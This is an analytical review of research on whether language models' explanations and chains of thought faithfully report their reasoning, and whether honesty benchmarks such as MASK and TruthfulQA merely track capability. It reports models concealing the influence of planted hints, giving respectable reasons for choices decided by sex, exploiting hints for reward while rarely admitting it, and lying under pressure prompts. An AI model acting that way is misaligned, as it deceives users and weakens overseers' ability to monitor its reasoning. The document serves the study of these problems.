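Other tests of faithfulness depend on catching a model in a mistake. For example, researchers add a misleading hint to the prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint's influence, which works only if the hint misleads the model. Better models make fewer such mistakes, so these tests have less to detect. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. To get a measure that still works on frontier models, they tested whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next.

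Their procedure involves a reference model, whose explanations are under test, and a predictor, which is another language model. The reference model might read a description of a patient, say whether the patient has heart disease, and explain why. The predictor then reads a description of a slightly different patient and predicts the reference model's answer. It does this once with the explanation and once without. Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

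NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, NSG is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, meaning the explanation removes 30% of the predictor's errors. A rise from 0.60 to 0.72 would give the same score. An explanation that makes predictions worse gets a negative score. The division can magnify noise when the predictor is already accurate. At a starting accuracy of 0.95, a gain of one percentage point gives a score of 0.20.

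The second patient has to be similar enough to the first for the explanation to apply. Mayne and colleagues object to inserting random words because this often produces odd or irrelevant inputs. They instead paired real records that differ in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. They used 7,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets: three on medical diagnosis or prognosis, three on employees, incomes and bank customers, and Moral Machines, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save.

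### Results from 18 newer models

Averaged over five predictors, NSG was positive for all 18 reference models and ranged from 11% to 37%. Raw accuracy gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The result held when Mayne and colleagues changed the set of predictors, and when they used the model's chain of thought instead of its explanation to the user.

NSG increased with model size in only some families. It rose at every step across the six Qwen 3 models and trended upward in Gemma 3, Google's family of small open models. The proprietary models, from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, showed no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models give weak explanations, and that explanation quality is no longer linked to size past a modest level of capability.

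They also counted explanations that were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them.

| Family | Smaller or cheaper model | Larger or stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B: 15.1% | 32B: 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 12.9% | 27B: 6.2% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 nano: 8.4% | GPT-5.2: 7.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku: 8.8% | Opus: 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 | Flash: 5.8% | Pro: 7.8% |

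The rate of highly misleading explanations falls from about 15% in the smallest model to about 7% in the frontier models of the time, but nearly all of the drop happens before the frontier. Gemma 3 27B, small enough to run on a single good graphics card, had a lower rate than GPT-5.2, and their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 3 Flash by a similar margin. So among reasonably good models, greater general capability does not reliably bring better explanations.

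That is some evidence of statistical separation, but it isn't very strong. The companies don't publish the sizes of their models, so "larger" here means little more than "sold as the stronger model". The tasks may also be too easy to distinguish a good model from an excellent one, since a heart disease record with nine features leaves little to explain.

Mayne and colleagues also report that stronger reasoning brought limited gains in faithfulness. This is evidence that faithfulness can be separated from capability only if the extra reasoning improved the models' answers. More reasoning usually helps models with difficult problems, but it probably adds little to a guess about whether an employee will resign.

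Inconsistency also lowers NSG, because a model that gives different answers to the same question is hard to predict, however well it explains each one. The researchers ran two models many times to find the highest NSG a perfect predictor could reach, which was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Their actual scores were almost the same, at 35.6% and 34.9%, so Qwen reached 46% of its ceiling and Gemma only 38%. If small models are less consistent than large ones, more consistent answers could explain part of the rise in NSG with size in Qwen 3. Checking this would require ceilings for the smaller models.

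One of the misleading cases shows how hard it is to tell inability from dishonesty. In a dilemma from Moral Machines, GPT-5.2 had to choose between carrying on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It carried on, and explained that with equal numbers it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Both models have the vocabulary to say that they preferred to save the women. They may not have had the information that sex decided the answer, or they may have had it and given a more respectable reason.

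If models were generally hiding disreputable reasons, misleading explanations should be most common when the two cases differ in something like race or sex. Mayne and colleagues mostly did not find this. When models predicted whether someone had a high income, a difference in education or occupation made a highly misleading explanation noticeably more likely, while a difference in race, sex or age had almost no effect. In the moral dilemmas, a difference in social values raised the risk by only about 10%. They conclude that the models had trouble putting complicated judgments into words. That seems to explain these averages better than concealment does, although it doesn't settle individual cases like the one above.

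### Models that edit their own inputs

A third kind of test showed the steepest trend with model size. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had each model classify a text and then make the smallest edit that would change its own answer. For example, a model that had called a film review negative might replace "dull" with "engaging". The model then classified the edited text in a new prompt. The researchers counted the explanation as faithful if the answer changed, so a model's faithfulness score is the share of its edits that changed its answer.

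The ten models came from Meta's Llama 3 family and from Qwen 2.5. They classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one sentence follows from another. Each doubling in size went with a rise of 11.9 percentage points in faithfulness (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 14.7), and the rank correlation between size and faithfulness was 0.87. But a straight line is a poor summary of the scores, which look like this when averaged over the three prompting methods in the study:

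| Parameters | Llama, reviews | Qwen, reviews | Llama, sentence pairs | Qwen, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B or 1.5B | 4% | 12% | 20% | 51% |
| 3B | 46% | 26% | 23% | 64% |
| 7B or 8B | 90% | 74% | 63% | 84% |
| 14B | – | 80% | – | 87% |
| 32B | – | 89% | – | 94% |
| 70B or 72B | 89% | 87% | 88% | 94% |

Most of the rise happens below 8 billion parameters. Qwen did not improve on either task between 32 and 72 billion. Between 8 and 70 billion, Llama gained 25 points on sentence pairs but did not improve on the reviews. Scores can't exceed 100%, so they have to level off somewhere, and the figure of 11.9 points per doubling describes small models and can't be extended to large ones.

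This test may also require little self-knowledge. To pass, a model has to turn a negative review into a clearly positive one and then recognize it as positive. A good writer could make a review positive enough for any competent classifier to label it correctly, without knowing how the classifier works. The regression behind the 11.9 points controls for dataset, model family and prompting method, but not task accuracy. A 1-billion-parameter model that edits badly or labels nearly everything negative will fail for reasons unrelated to self-report.

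The edits stayed close to the original text at all sizes, so the larger models weren't succeeding by rewriting everything. The share of changes that fell on words human annotators had marked as evidence for the label also rose by 3.2 points per doubling of model size. Kalyvas and colleagues take this to mean that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. Larger models may instead be better at locating the evidence that people would use, and their decisions may happen to depend on it.

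One of the prompting methods slightly supports the second reading. It required models to list the words responsible for their answer and then change only those. This gave the highest agreement with the human annotators in 15 of 20 comparisons, but it did not consistently make the edits more faithful and in many cases made them less so. *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, whose explanations largely agreed with human judgment but did not fully follow the model's decision process.

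### Why the studies disagree about size

Two other studies don't fit a simple upward trend. According to Mayne and colleagues, *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) found mixed effects of scale, and Matton and colleagues (2025) found negative effects.

The range of model sizes each study tested accounts for a good part of the disagreement. Studies that start from models with about a billion parameters find that faithfulness rises with size, because models that small are bad at almost everything. The open models in Mayne and colleagues' study follow the trend in the 75-model study, and the trend disappears only among the proprietary models, which start from a much higher level. Scores in the editing study flatten in the same way. But range can't explain all of the disagreement, because Siegel and colleagues still found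 gains among the larger models in each family, at sizes where scores on the editing test had mostly stopped improving.

The metrics also measure different things. Word insertion tests check whether an explanation mentions a particular word. NSG measures how useful the explanation is to a reader, and the editing test measures whether the model can produce a text that it will classify differently. Parcalabescu and Frank's method estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and compares the two. It doesn't examine what the explanation says, so an explanation that draws on the right parts of the input could score well even if its claims about them are false. There is no reason to expect all these scores to grow with model size at the same rate.

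In Mayne and colleagues' results, NSG differed more between tasks than between the best and worst models. Averaged over models, it was 42.8% for predicting diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Matton and colleagues likewise found models less faithful on ethical questions. Developers train models to give acceptable answers to such questions, and a more capable model may have learned more thoroughly what an acceptable reason sounds like. Faithfulness could therefore fall with model size on ethical tasks and rise with it on commonsense tasks.

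That is only a hypothesis. None of the three groups discussed in detail here ran another group's test on its own models, so the effects of range, metric and task can't yet be separated. An experiment that applied word insertion, NSG and self-editing to the same dozen models, on both medical and moral questions, would do more to settle this than another large survey with a single metric.

### Whether writing skill could produce the rise

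Larger models write better, and that alone would raise their scores on the editing test and on CT, which favors longer explanations. It would not be enough for phi-CCT, because explanations have to mention words that changed the answer more often than words that didn't, and writing fluently doesn't help a model tell them apart. The small difference between pretrained and instruction-tuned models also suggests that better writing is not enough.

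A more serious rival explanation, which Siegel and colleagues raise themselves, is that larger models understand the task better. If there is one natural way to solve a problem, a competent model will solve it that way, and an explanation that sounds right to a person will also be faithful. In the guitar example, anybody who understands the sentences can see that "silently" is what matters. A large model could name that word by working out what a sensible reader would say, without using any information about its own computation. As models got better at the task, their answers and explanations would then improve together, and faithfulness would rise with scale even if no model had any self-knowledge.

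Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that task understanding accounts for most, but not all, of the benefit of self-explanations. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped predictors nearly as much as the model's own. The paper's analysis of one model during training also hints that faithfulness can rise after pretraining without a change in model size. Task understanding is still the main candidate explanation for the rise in faithfulness across sizes.

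Siegel and colleagues suggest using tasks with more than one plausible route to the answer. Researchers would change the input to affect only one route, then check whether the model reports the route it took. General knowledge of the task would not be enough for an accurate report, because a sensible reader couldn't tell which route the model had used.

They also suggest tasks where a model can get full marks only by using information it was told to ignore. The trends with size described above all come from settings where the model had little to gain from hiding its reasons, so they reflect its ability to explain itself much more than its willingness. On tasks that reward using forbidden information, a model's size would not help predict whether it would give a true explanation or an innocent-sounding one.

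## Chain-of-thought tests whose scores depend on accuracy

Most of those tests grade an explanation that a model gives for its answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so researchers can run two further tests. They can remove the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or plant a hint in the question and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Each test produces a percentage that researchers can compare across weak and strong models. But a model's percentage can also change because it knows more answers or is harder to mislead, even if it reasons just as honestly as before.

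### Answering with and without the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had models answer the same multiple-choice questions twice, once immediately and once after writing out their reasoning. They counted how often the two answers matched. A match suggests the model would have reached its answer without the reasoning, so they took a high share of matches as a sign of low causal faithfulness.

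The models came from a series with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On six of the eight question sets, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer most often, so it counted as the most faithful. On addition problems, matches became more common as the models grew and as the sums got easier. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a summary of this paper and a companion one, concluded that a smaller model may be the more transparent choice where faithful reasoning matters.

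However, a model that already knows the answer gives the same answer both times, like the model that writes out correct steps for a sum it finds easy. The test counts this match against it, so the model fails even if its reasoning is accurate.

The effect can be large. On a set of easy science questions, the 175-billion-parameter model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning. Even if its errors with and without reasoning fell on entirely different questions, at least 92% of its answers had to match.

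Accuracy also predicts how one model scores on different tasks. Lanham and colleagues cut the 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning short at various points and measured how much this changed its answers. The resulting score was 0.44 for algebra problems, where the model got 28% right without reasoning, and 0.02 for the easy science questions. Across the eight question sets, the correlation between this score and accuracy without reasoning is −0.94 (calculated here from the paper's figures). Model size can't explain this correlation, because all eight scores come from one model.

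Lanham and colleagues expected something like this. They suggested that larger models might look less faithful because they can often predict the answer without reasoning, and they accepted that reasoning a model writes after settling on its conclusion may still be faithful. Their test does measure whether the model needed its reasoning. They also checked whether the content of the reasoning mattered. Replacing it with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, and rewording it left accuracy almost unchanged.

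The companion paper shows that the score depends on how a model reasons as well as on what it knows. When researchers had a model break each question into smaller ones, cutting or corrupting its reasoning changed its answers more than with an ordinary chain of thought. But answering each smaller question separately was also the least accurate of the reasoning methods. Errors in reasoning also change answers, so some of the apparent gain in faithfulness may have come from worse reasoning.

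### Correcting for a favorite letter

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment on the open model families Llama 2, FLAN and Pythia DPO. The Pythia DPO models have only 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest gave matching answers almost 100% of the time while scoring no better than chance, so knowledge of the correct answers can't explain its matches.

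The model was picking the same letter nearly every time. TruthfulQA, one of the question sets, always lists the correct option as A, and the model scored 100% on it without reasoning. Its score fell to 26% when the researchers shuffled the options.

To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues measured how often a model picks the same letter when the options are shuffled, and divided by it:

U = P(same answer with and without chain of thought)

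N = P(same letter before and after shuffling, both times without chain of thought)

normalized score = U / N

A higher score is meant to indicate less faithful reasoning. The correction flattened the curve for the weak models, whose high scores had come mostly from favoring certain answer letters. It also made the score follow accuracy much more closely. R², the share of variation in one measure explained by a straight-line fit to the other, rose from 0.025 to 0.740.

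The normalized score rises with competence by construction. Three imaginary models answering questions with four options show why. (This arithmetic is an illustration and doesn't come from the paper.)

| Model | Accuracy | U | N | U / N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 25% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always right | 100% | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |

The perfect model gets the worst score because it always picks the correct answer, which keeps the same letter only a quarter of the time.

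The same holds for models in between. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers without reasoning and guesses the rest without favoring any letter. If reasoning never changes a right answer, its answers with and without reasoning match on everything it knows and on a quarter of the rest. U is therefore k + (1 − k)/4, which is also its accuracy without reasoning. N is 0.25, so the normalized score is four times that accuracy, whatever the model writes in its chain of thought.

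The published results fit this closely. In another version of the experiment, Bentham and colleagues dealt with letter preference by shuffling the options between the two answers. These are the results for a set of harder science questions:

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Matching answers, same order | Matching answers, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia DPO 70M | 25% | 100% | 23% |
| Pythia DPO 1B | 25% | 38% | 23% |
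| Pythia DPO 2.8B | 25% | 32% | 22% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55% | 65% | 52% |
| Llama 2 13B | 64% | 69% | 63% |
| Llama 2 70B | 77% | 77% | 75% |

With shuffled options, the share of matching answers is within three points of accuracy without reasoning for every model in the table. Across all models and question sets, the share's R² with accuracy was 0.862. On the algebra problems, the share tracked accuracy without reasoning rather than with it. Reasoning raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy from 23% to 38%, but its answers matched 24% of the time.

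The table also shows why the uncorrected score had almost no linear relation to accuracy. Matches are common in the smallest model because it keeps choosing the same letter. They are rare in the slightly larger Pythia models, which looked most faithful because they were guessing. They are common again in the Llama models because they answer many questions correctly.

Bentham and colleagues couldn't test the original study's proprietary models, so they don't know whether a favorite letter affected those results. They found that the turning point at 13 billion parameters didn't hold in other model families. Matches began to rise with size at about 1 billion parameters in Pythia DPO, and apparently below 7 billion in Llama 2. Bentham and colleagues advise against using the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness. Larger models may have scored lower on "faithfulness" simply because they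 had learned more answers, whether or not their reasoning was honest.

A fairer comparison would use models that are equally accurate when they answer without reasoning. Researchers could save copies of a large model during training and compare a small model with the copy that matches its accuracy.

### Planting a hint in the question

The second test, from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), uses prompts that nudge a model toward a particular answer, for example by attributing that answer to someone else. Models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, often followed the nudge and wrote reasoning that never mentioned it. This test comes closer to measuring honesty than the same-answer test does, because it examines the content of the reasoning.

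Researchers usually ask a question, ask it again with a hint pointing to a different answer, and keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. They then count how often its reasoning mentions the hint's influence.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used this procedure on reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. The questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. One hint was that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. A judge model counted an admission only if the reasoning described the hint's effect on the answer, so repeating the hint wasn't enough.

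| Hint | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the right answer in the examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer presented as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| "Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

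DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the professor's influence 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, did so only 7% of the time. Size can't explain the difference because both come from the same base model, but capability might, since R1's training also made it much better at hard problems.

Chua and Evans suggest a different cause. Developers often train ordinary models with a reward model, which scores the whole response for how much people would like it. R1's training mostly rewarded correct final answers, whatever the reasoning looked like. To see which reasoning a reward model might score higher, they had GPT-4o rate pairs of responses that gave the same answer, only one of which admitted using the hint. GPT-4o rated the response without the admission higher in 63% to 71% of the pairs that had a winner, depending on which model wrote them. This evidence is indirect, because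 GPT-4o was standing in for the developers' unreleased reward models. If the explanation is right, ordinary models conceal hints partly because they were trained to produce reasoning that people like, and greater capability alone wouldn't change that.

DeepSeek trained a copy of Llama 70B on reasoning written by R1, and this copy admitted the professor's influence 48% of the time, against almost 0% for the original. So further training can change the rate a great deal without changing the model's size. But this training also taught the model to reason, so it changed more than self-report.

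Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested six types of hint and found lower rates. According to later work that builds on theirs, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned reward. The models learned to succeed at the task by exploiting the hint, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

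### What happens when a model resists the hint

When a hint doesn't change a model's answer, the model has no influence to admit. Mayne and colleagues designed Normalized Simulatability Gain to avoid this vanishing signal problem. Chua and Evans report that their hints typically changed 10% to 30% of the reasoning models' answers, and that some models were more resistant to particular hints. The admission rate therefore covers only a minority of the questions, and those questions differ between models.

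Fewer cases make the rate noisier, and those cases may also be less typical. A model that is hard to sway probably follows hints mostly on questions where it was already unsure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally open models both admit to 80% of the hints that settled an unsure answer and 30% of the hints that changed a confident one.

| Model | Unsure answers changed | Confident answers changed | Admissions overall |
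|---|---|---|---|
| Easily swayed | 100, of which 80 admitted | 300, of which 90 admitted | 170 of 400 (43%) |
| Hard to sway | 100, of which 80 admitted | 20, of which 6 admitted | 86 of 120 (72%) |

The second model seems far more honest, but the whole difference comes from which answers the hint changed. If models acknowledged hints more often when the hints overturned confident answers, the error would go in the opposite direction. Researchers can't tell the direction of the error without knowing each model's confidence before the hint.

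Resistance to hints can also make an honest model look dishonest. Chua and Evans found that models changed their answers about 1% to 5% of the time because of randomness or small differences in the prompt. Suppose that 3 answers in every 100 would have moved to the hinted option by accident. If a model makes 30 such switches, the hint caused 27 of them, so an honest model can score at most 90%. If it makes only 5, the hint caused 2, and the maximum falls to 40%. Chua and Evans limited this problem by choosing hints that changed answers more often than chance variation did.

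A model that always claims a hint influenced it would score 100%, so they also checked for false positives using the F1 score, which combines the share of influential hints a model admits with the share of its admissions that are true. The reasoning models still scored higher than the ordinary ones. But F1 also depends on how often hints change a model's answers. A model that admits 60% of influential hints and wrongly claims influence in 5% of other cases gets an F1 of 0.70 if hints change 30% of its answers, and 0.59 if they change 10%.

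The hints in these experiments usually point to wrong answers, so the resulting admission rates may be a poor guide to how openly a model acknowledges helpful hints. In a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers (2025), DeepSeek-R1 reportedly acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Twelve open-weight reasoning models

The largest comparison here is *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which covers 12 reasoning models from nine developers. All are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download them. They answered 300 questions from MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The six types of hint included a professor's opinion, a claim about the model's own earlier answer, and an answer supposedly taken from a stolen key. Five of these were added text and produced 10,276 switches. (The sixth reordered the options, and Young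 left it out of the main analysis of admissions.)

The models admitted 69.7% of the hints that changed their answers, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The number of active parameters (those a model uses for each token) explained very little of this variation (R² = 0.07). The rates for two models with 32 billion parameters, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B, differed by almost 25 percentage points.

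These figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young also used a second method that first searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and passed only the unclear cases to three other models. That method gave an overall rate of 82.6% and changed several comparisons.

| Model | Accuracy without hints | Admissions, Claude judge | Admissions, phrase search first |
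|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 91% | 90% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87% | 75% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85% | 68% | 99% |
| QwQ-32B | 79% | 56% | 67% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 73% | 81% | 72% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 73% | 63% | 75% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 72% | 61% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 72% | 40% | 37% |

The gap between the two 32-billion-parameter models shrinks from 24.7 points to 5.4. Qwen3.5-27B rises from seventh of the twelve to first, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth. The correlation between the two methods' rankings is only about 0.67 (calculated from the published rates), although Young describes the rankings as stable.

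The two methods disagree most about the professor's opinion. The Claude judge found that models admitted its influence 53.9% of the time, while the other method gave 97.3%. Models evidently often mention the professor without saying that the opinion changed their answer. Whether that counts as honest depends on what the reader needs. A mention is enough to alert someone checking for outside influence, but it doesn't show that the model would otherwise have answered differently.

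The result also depends on which text the researcher examines. In a rough keyword count, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, referred to the hint in 93% of its reasoning traces and in none of its final answers. Young calls this suppression. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt told models to select exactly one answer, and a short final answer leaves out almost all of the reasoning. Still, a user who sees only the final answer gets no warning that the hint may have influenced it.

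Differences in hint wording and in how admissions are judged probably also explain much of the disagreement between studies of the same model. Chen and colleagues found an admission rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while Young found 74.8%. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of admission, and says that the model may have been updated between the two studies.

### Size, accuracy and training

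Active parameters are a poor measure of capability for these models. GPT-OSS-120B uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, yet it answered 85% of the questions correctly, more than QwQ-32B, which uses 32 billion. The R² of 0.07 between active parameters and how often models admit using hints is therefore weak evidence that such admissions have little to do with capability.

Accuracy predicts admissions much better than size does. The R² between accuracy without hints and admission rate, calculated from Young's published rates, is 0.47 with the Claude judge and 0.56 with the other method. These figures are rough because they cover only 12 models, and the correlation could have several causes. More accurate models may be better at writing out what they are considering, they may come from developers with better training methods, or they may be following hints on different questions. Even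 if stronger models admit more planted hints, their reasoning may not be easier to monitor in general. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, was less monitorable.

The best evidence for separation in this study comes from models with similar accuracy. The last four models in the table differ by at most 1.5 points in accuracy, but their admission rates range from 40% to 81% with one judging method and from 37% to 75% with the other. Differences in susceptibility probably don't explain the whole range. Hints swayed Seed-1.6-Flash 22% of the time on average and Nemotron-Nano-9B 25% of the time, yet their admission rates differ by at least 21 points under either method. Different types of hint may have swayed the two models, though, which matters because admission rates varied widely between types. Multiple-choice accuracy is also only one part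 of general capability.

Young concludes that training method matters more than size. This is plausible, and the comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and V3 also suggests it, but the 12 models don't establish it. Young lists the training method of six models as "RL" (reinforcement learning), and these six include the models with the highest and lowest admission rates. If training explains the variation in admission rates, the important differences are in details that this label doesn't capture.

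In both families where Young compares an older model with a newer one, the newer model acknowledged hints more often. The rate rose from 75% to 90% for DeepSeek and from 56% to 68% for Qwen. But the newer models were also more accurate, so the increases could have come from better training for honesty or from better training in general.

Young has published the individual responses, so other researchers could compare two models only on the questions where the same hint changed both models' answers. This would remove much of the difference between their samples, although one model might still have been more confident in its original answer than the other.

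## Honesty benchmarks correlated with general capability

Accuracy on one test captures little of general capability, so researchers also measure capability on many unrelated tasks and check how closely scores on an honesty benchmark correlate with it across models. If both measures rank the models in nearly the same order, the honesty benchmark adds very little information to the capability measure.

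### A capability score from twelve benchmarks

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran this check on a wide range of safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting capability gains as safety gains. They built a table of model scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, with one row per model and one column per test. They rescaled each column to mean 0 and variance 1 so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.

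They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. This sum is the first principal component, and its value for a model is that model's capability score:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's rescaled score on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. Among 26 chat models, the capability score captured 70.8% of the variance in all 12 tests. Mixtral 8x22B, a strong open model of the time, scored 4.85, while the tiny Qwen 1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. The last step was to calculate the Spearman rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on a safety benchmark. This correlation is 1 if both sets of scores rank the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

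TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and researchers often use it in work on truthfulness and deception. In chat models, its correlation was 0.81 with the capability score and 0.83 with training compute. In base models, its correlation with the capability score was 0.70. A typical one of the 12 capability tests should correlate with the score at about 0.84 (the square root of 0.708), so in chat models TruthfulQA correlates with capability almost as strongly as a capability test does.

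More capable chat models did worse on a test of sycophancy, which measures how often a model repeats the answer the user prefers. The correlation between score and capability was −0.67. Sycophancy is closer to dishonesty than a wrong answer about a misconception is, although the test doesn't check what the model believes. So two benchmarks that a developer might cite as evidence of honesty correlated strongly with capability, but in opposite directions.

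*Safetywashing* acknowledges that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Random scores, for example, would be unrelated to capability but wouldn't measure honesty either.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) later tested how reliable this kind of check is, using four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. None of the four measures honesty, but the problems the paper found apply to honesty benchmarks too. It measured capability by averaging each model's standardized scores on MMLU and GPQA.

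One of the four benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, its official F1 score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of harmless records that a model labeled safe correlated at only 0.16. The same answers can therefore correlate strongly or weakly with capability, depending on the scoring formula. A model that labels every record unsafe would get an F1 score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

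The number of models mattered just as much. Scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models but +0.02 across 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, either positive or negative.

### How MASK separates lying from ignorance

TruthfulQA can't distinguish a model that doesn't know the truth from one that knows it and says something else. Richard Ren, who also led *Safetywashing*, built MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) with a partly different team to measure these two cases separately. It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each example concerns a checkable proposition, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%", and goes through four steps.

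1. The model answers neutral questions about the proposition three times. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, it also gets two indirect questions. If its answers agree, they count as its belief. If they conflict, it has no belief on that item.
2. In a separate conversation, the model receives a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to say something false. For example, it may have to write a press statement for an organization that would benefit from a falsehood.
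3. A judge model works out what each answer claims about the proposition, and a program compares the claims. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief. If it avoids taking a position, it has evaded.
4. The program compares the belief with the truth to get an accuracy score. The statement under pressure plays no part in this.

The pressure prompts come in six types. One type, about widely known facts, makes up 20.6% of the items, according to Scale Labs, which runs a public leaderboard for the benchmark. Other types ask the model to invent statistics, write disinformation, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or stand by a false statement it has made. In the sixth type, the prompt supplies the fact, so the benchmark doesn't need to ask the model what it believes. People wrote the pressure prompts because model-written prompts proved repetitive and poor.

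Ren and colleagues checked the automatic scoring against their own labels on 150 examples and found 86.4% agreement. The benchmark counts only false statements, so misleading by omission doesn't count as lying. Ren and colleagues also assume intent to mislead from the prompt's setup and don't test for it in each answer.

The MASK Benchmark reports how often language models lie under pressure. Among the ten leading models in its main table, lie rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models with known or estimated training compute, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest. The Spearman correlation with compute was +0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty, defined as one minus the lie rate.

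In a summary for the Alignment Forum, Ren and colleagues state the result more cautiously: "Honesty does not correlate with general capability." A correlation of −0.60 is much stronger than that, but the weaker statement may be safer because the score is biased in favor of weak models.

### Items on which a model has no belief

An item counts as "not a lie" if the model has no consistent belief about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak model has beliefs on 40% of the items and lies on half of those. It lies on 20% of all items, so its honesty score is 80%. A strong model has beliefs on 90% of the items and lies on 40% of those, which is 36% of all items, so it scores 64%. The strong model gets the lower score even though it is less likely to lie about something it believes.

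The same rule also makes accuracy and honesty scores diverge, because an item on which the model has no belief counts as wrong for accuracy but as not lying for honesty. AgentHarm has a similar flaw, in that it counts a model as safe if the model attempts a harmful task and fails.

Ren and colleagues' full results show how much this could matter. In the table below, "neither" covers evasions and items without a belief. The fifth column, calculated from their figures, gives lies as a share of lies and honest answers combined.

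| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Lies among clear answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14% | 13% | 73% | 49% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16% | 15% | 69% | 49% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 31% | 34% | 36% | 52% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 27% | 48% | 26% | 64% | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23% | 49% | 28% | 68% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22% | 28% | 50% | 56% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21% | 54% | 26% | 72% | 72% |
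| Grok 2 | 14% | 63% | 23% | 82% | 73% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48% | 27% | 26% | 36% | 82% |

Llama 3.2 1B has half the lie rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it gives less than a third as many honest answers. On yes-or-no propositions, a model that answered at random would contradict its recorded belief half the time. The two smallest models are close to that figure, so many of their "lies" may be noise.

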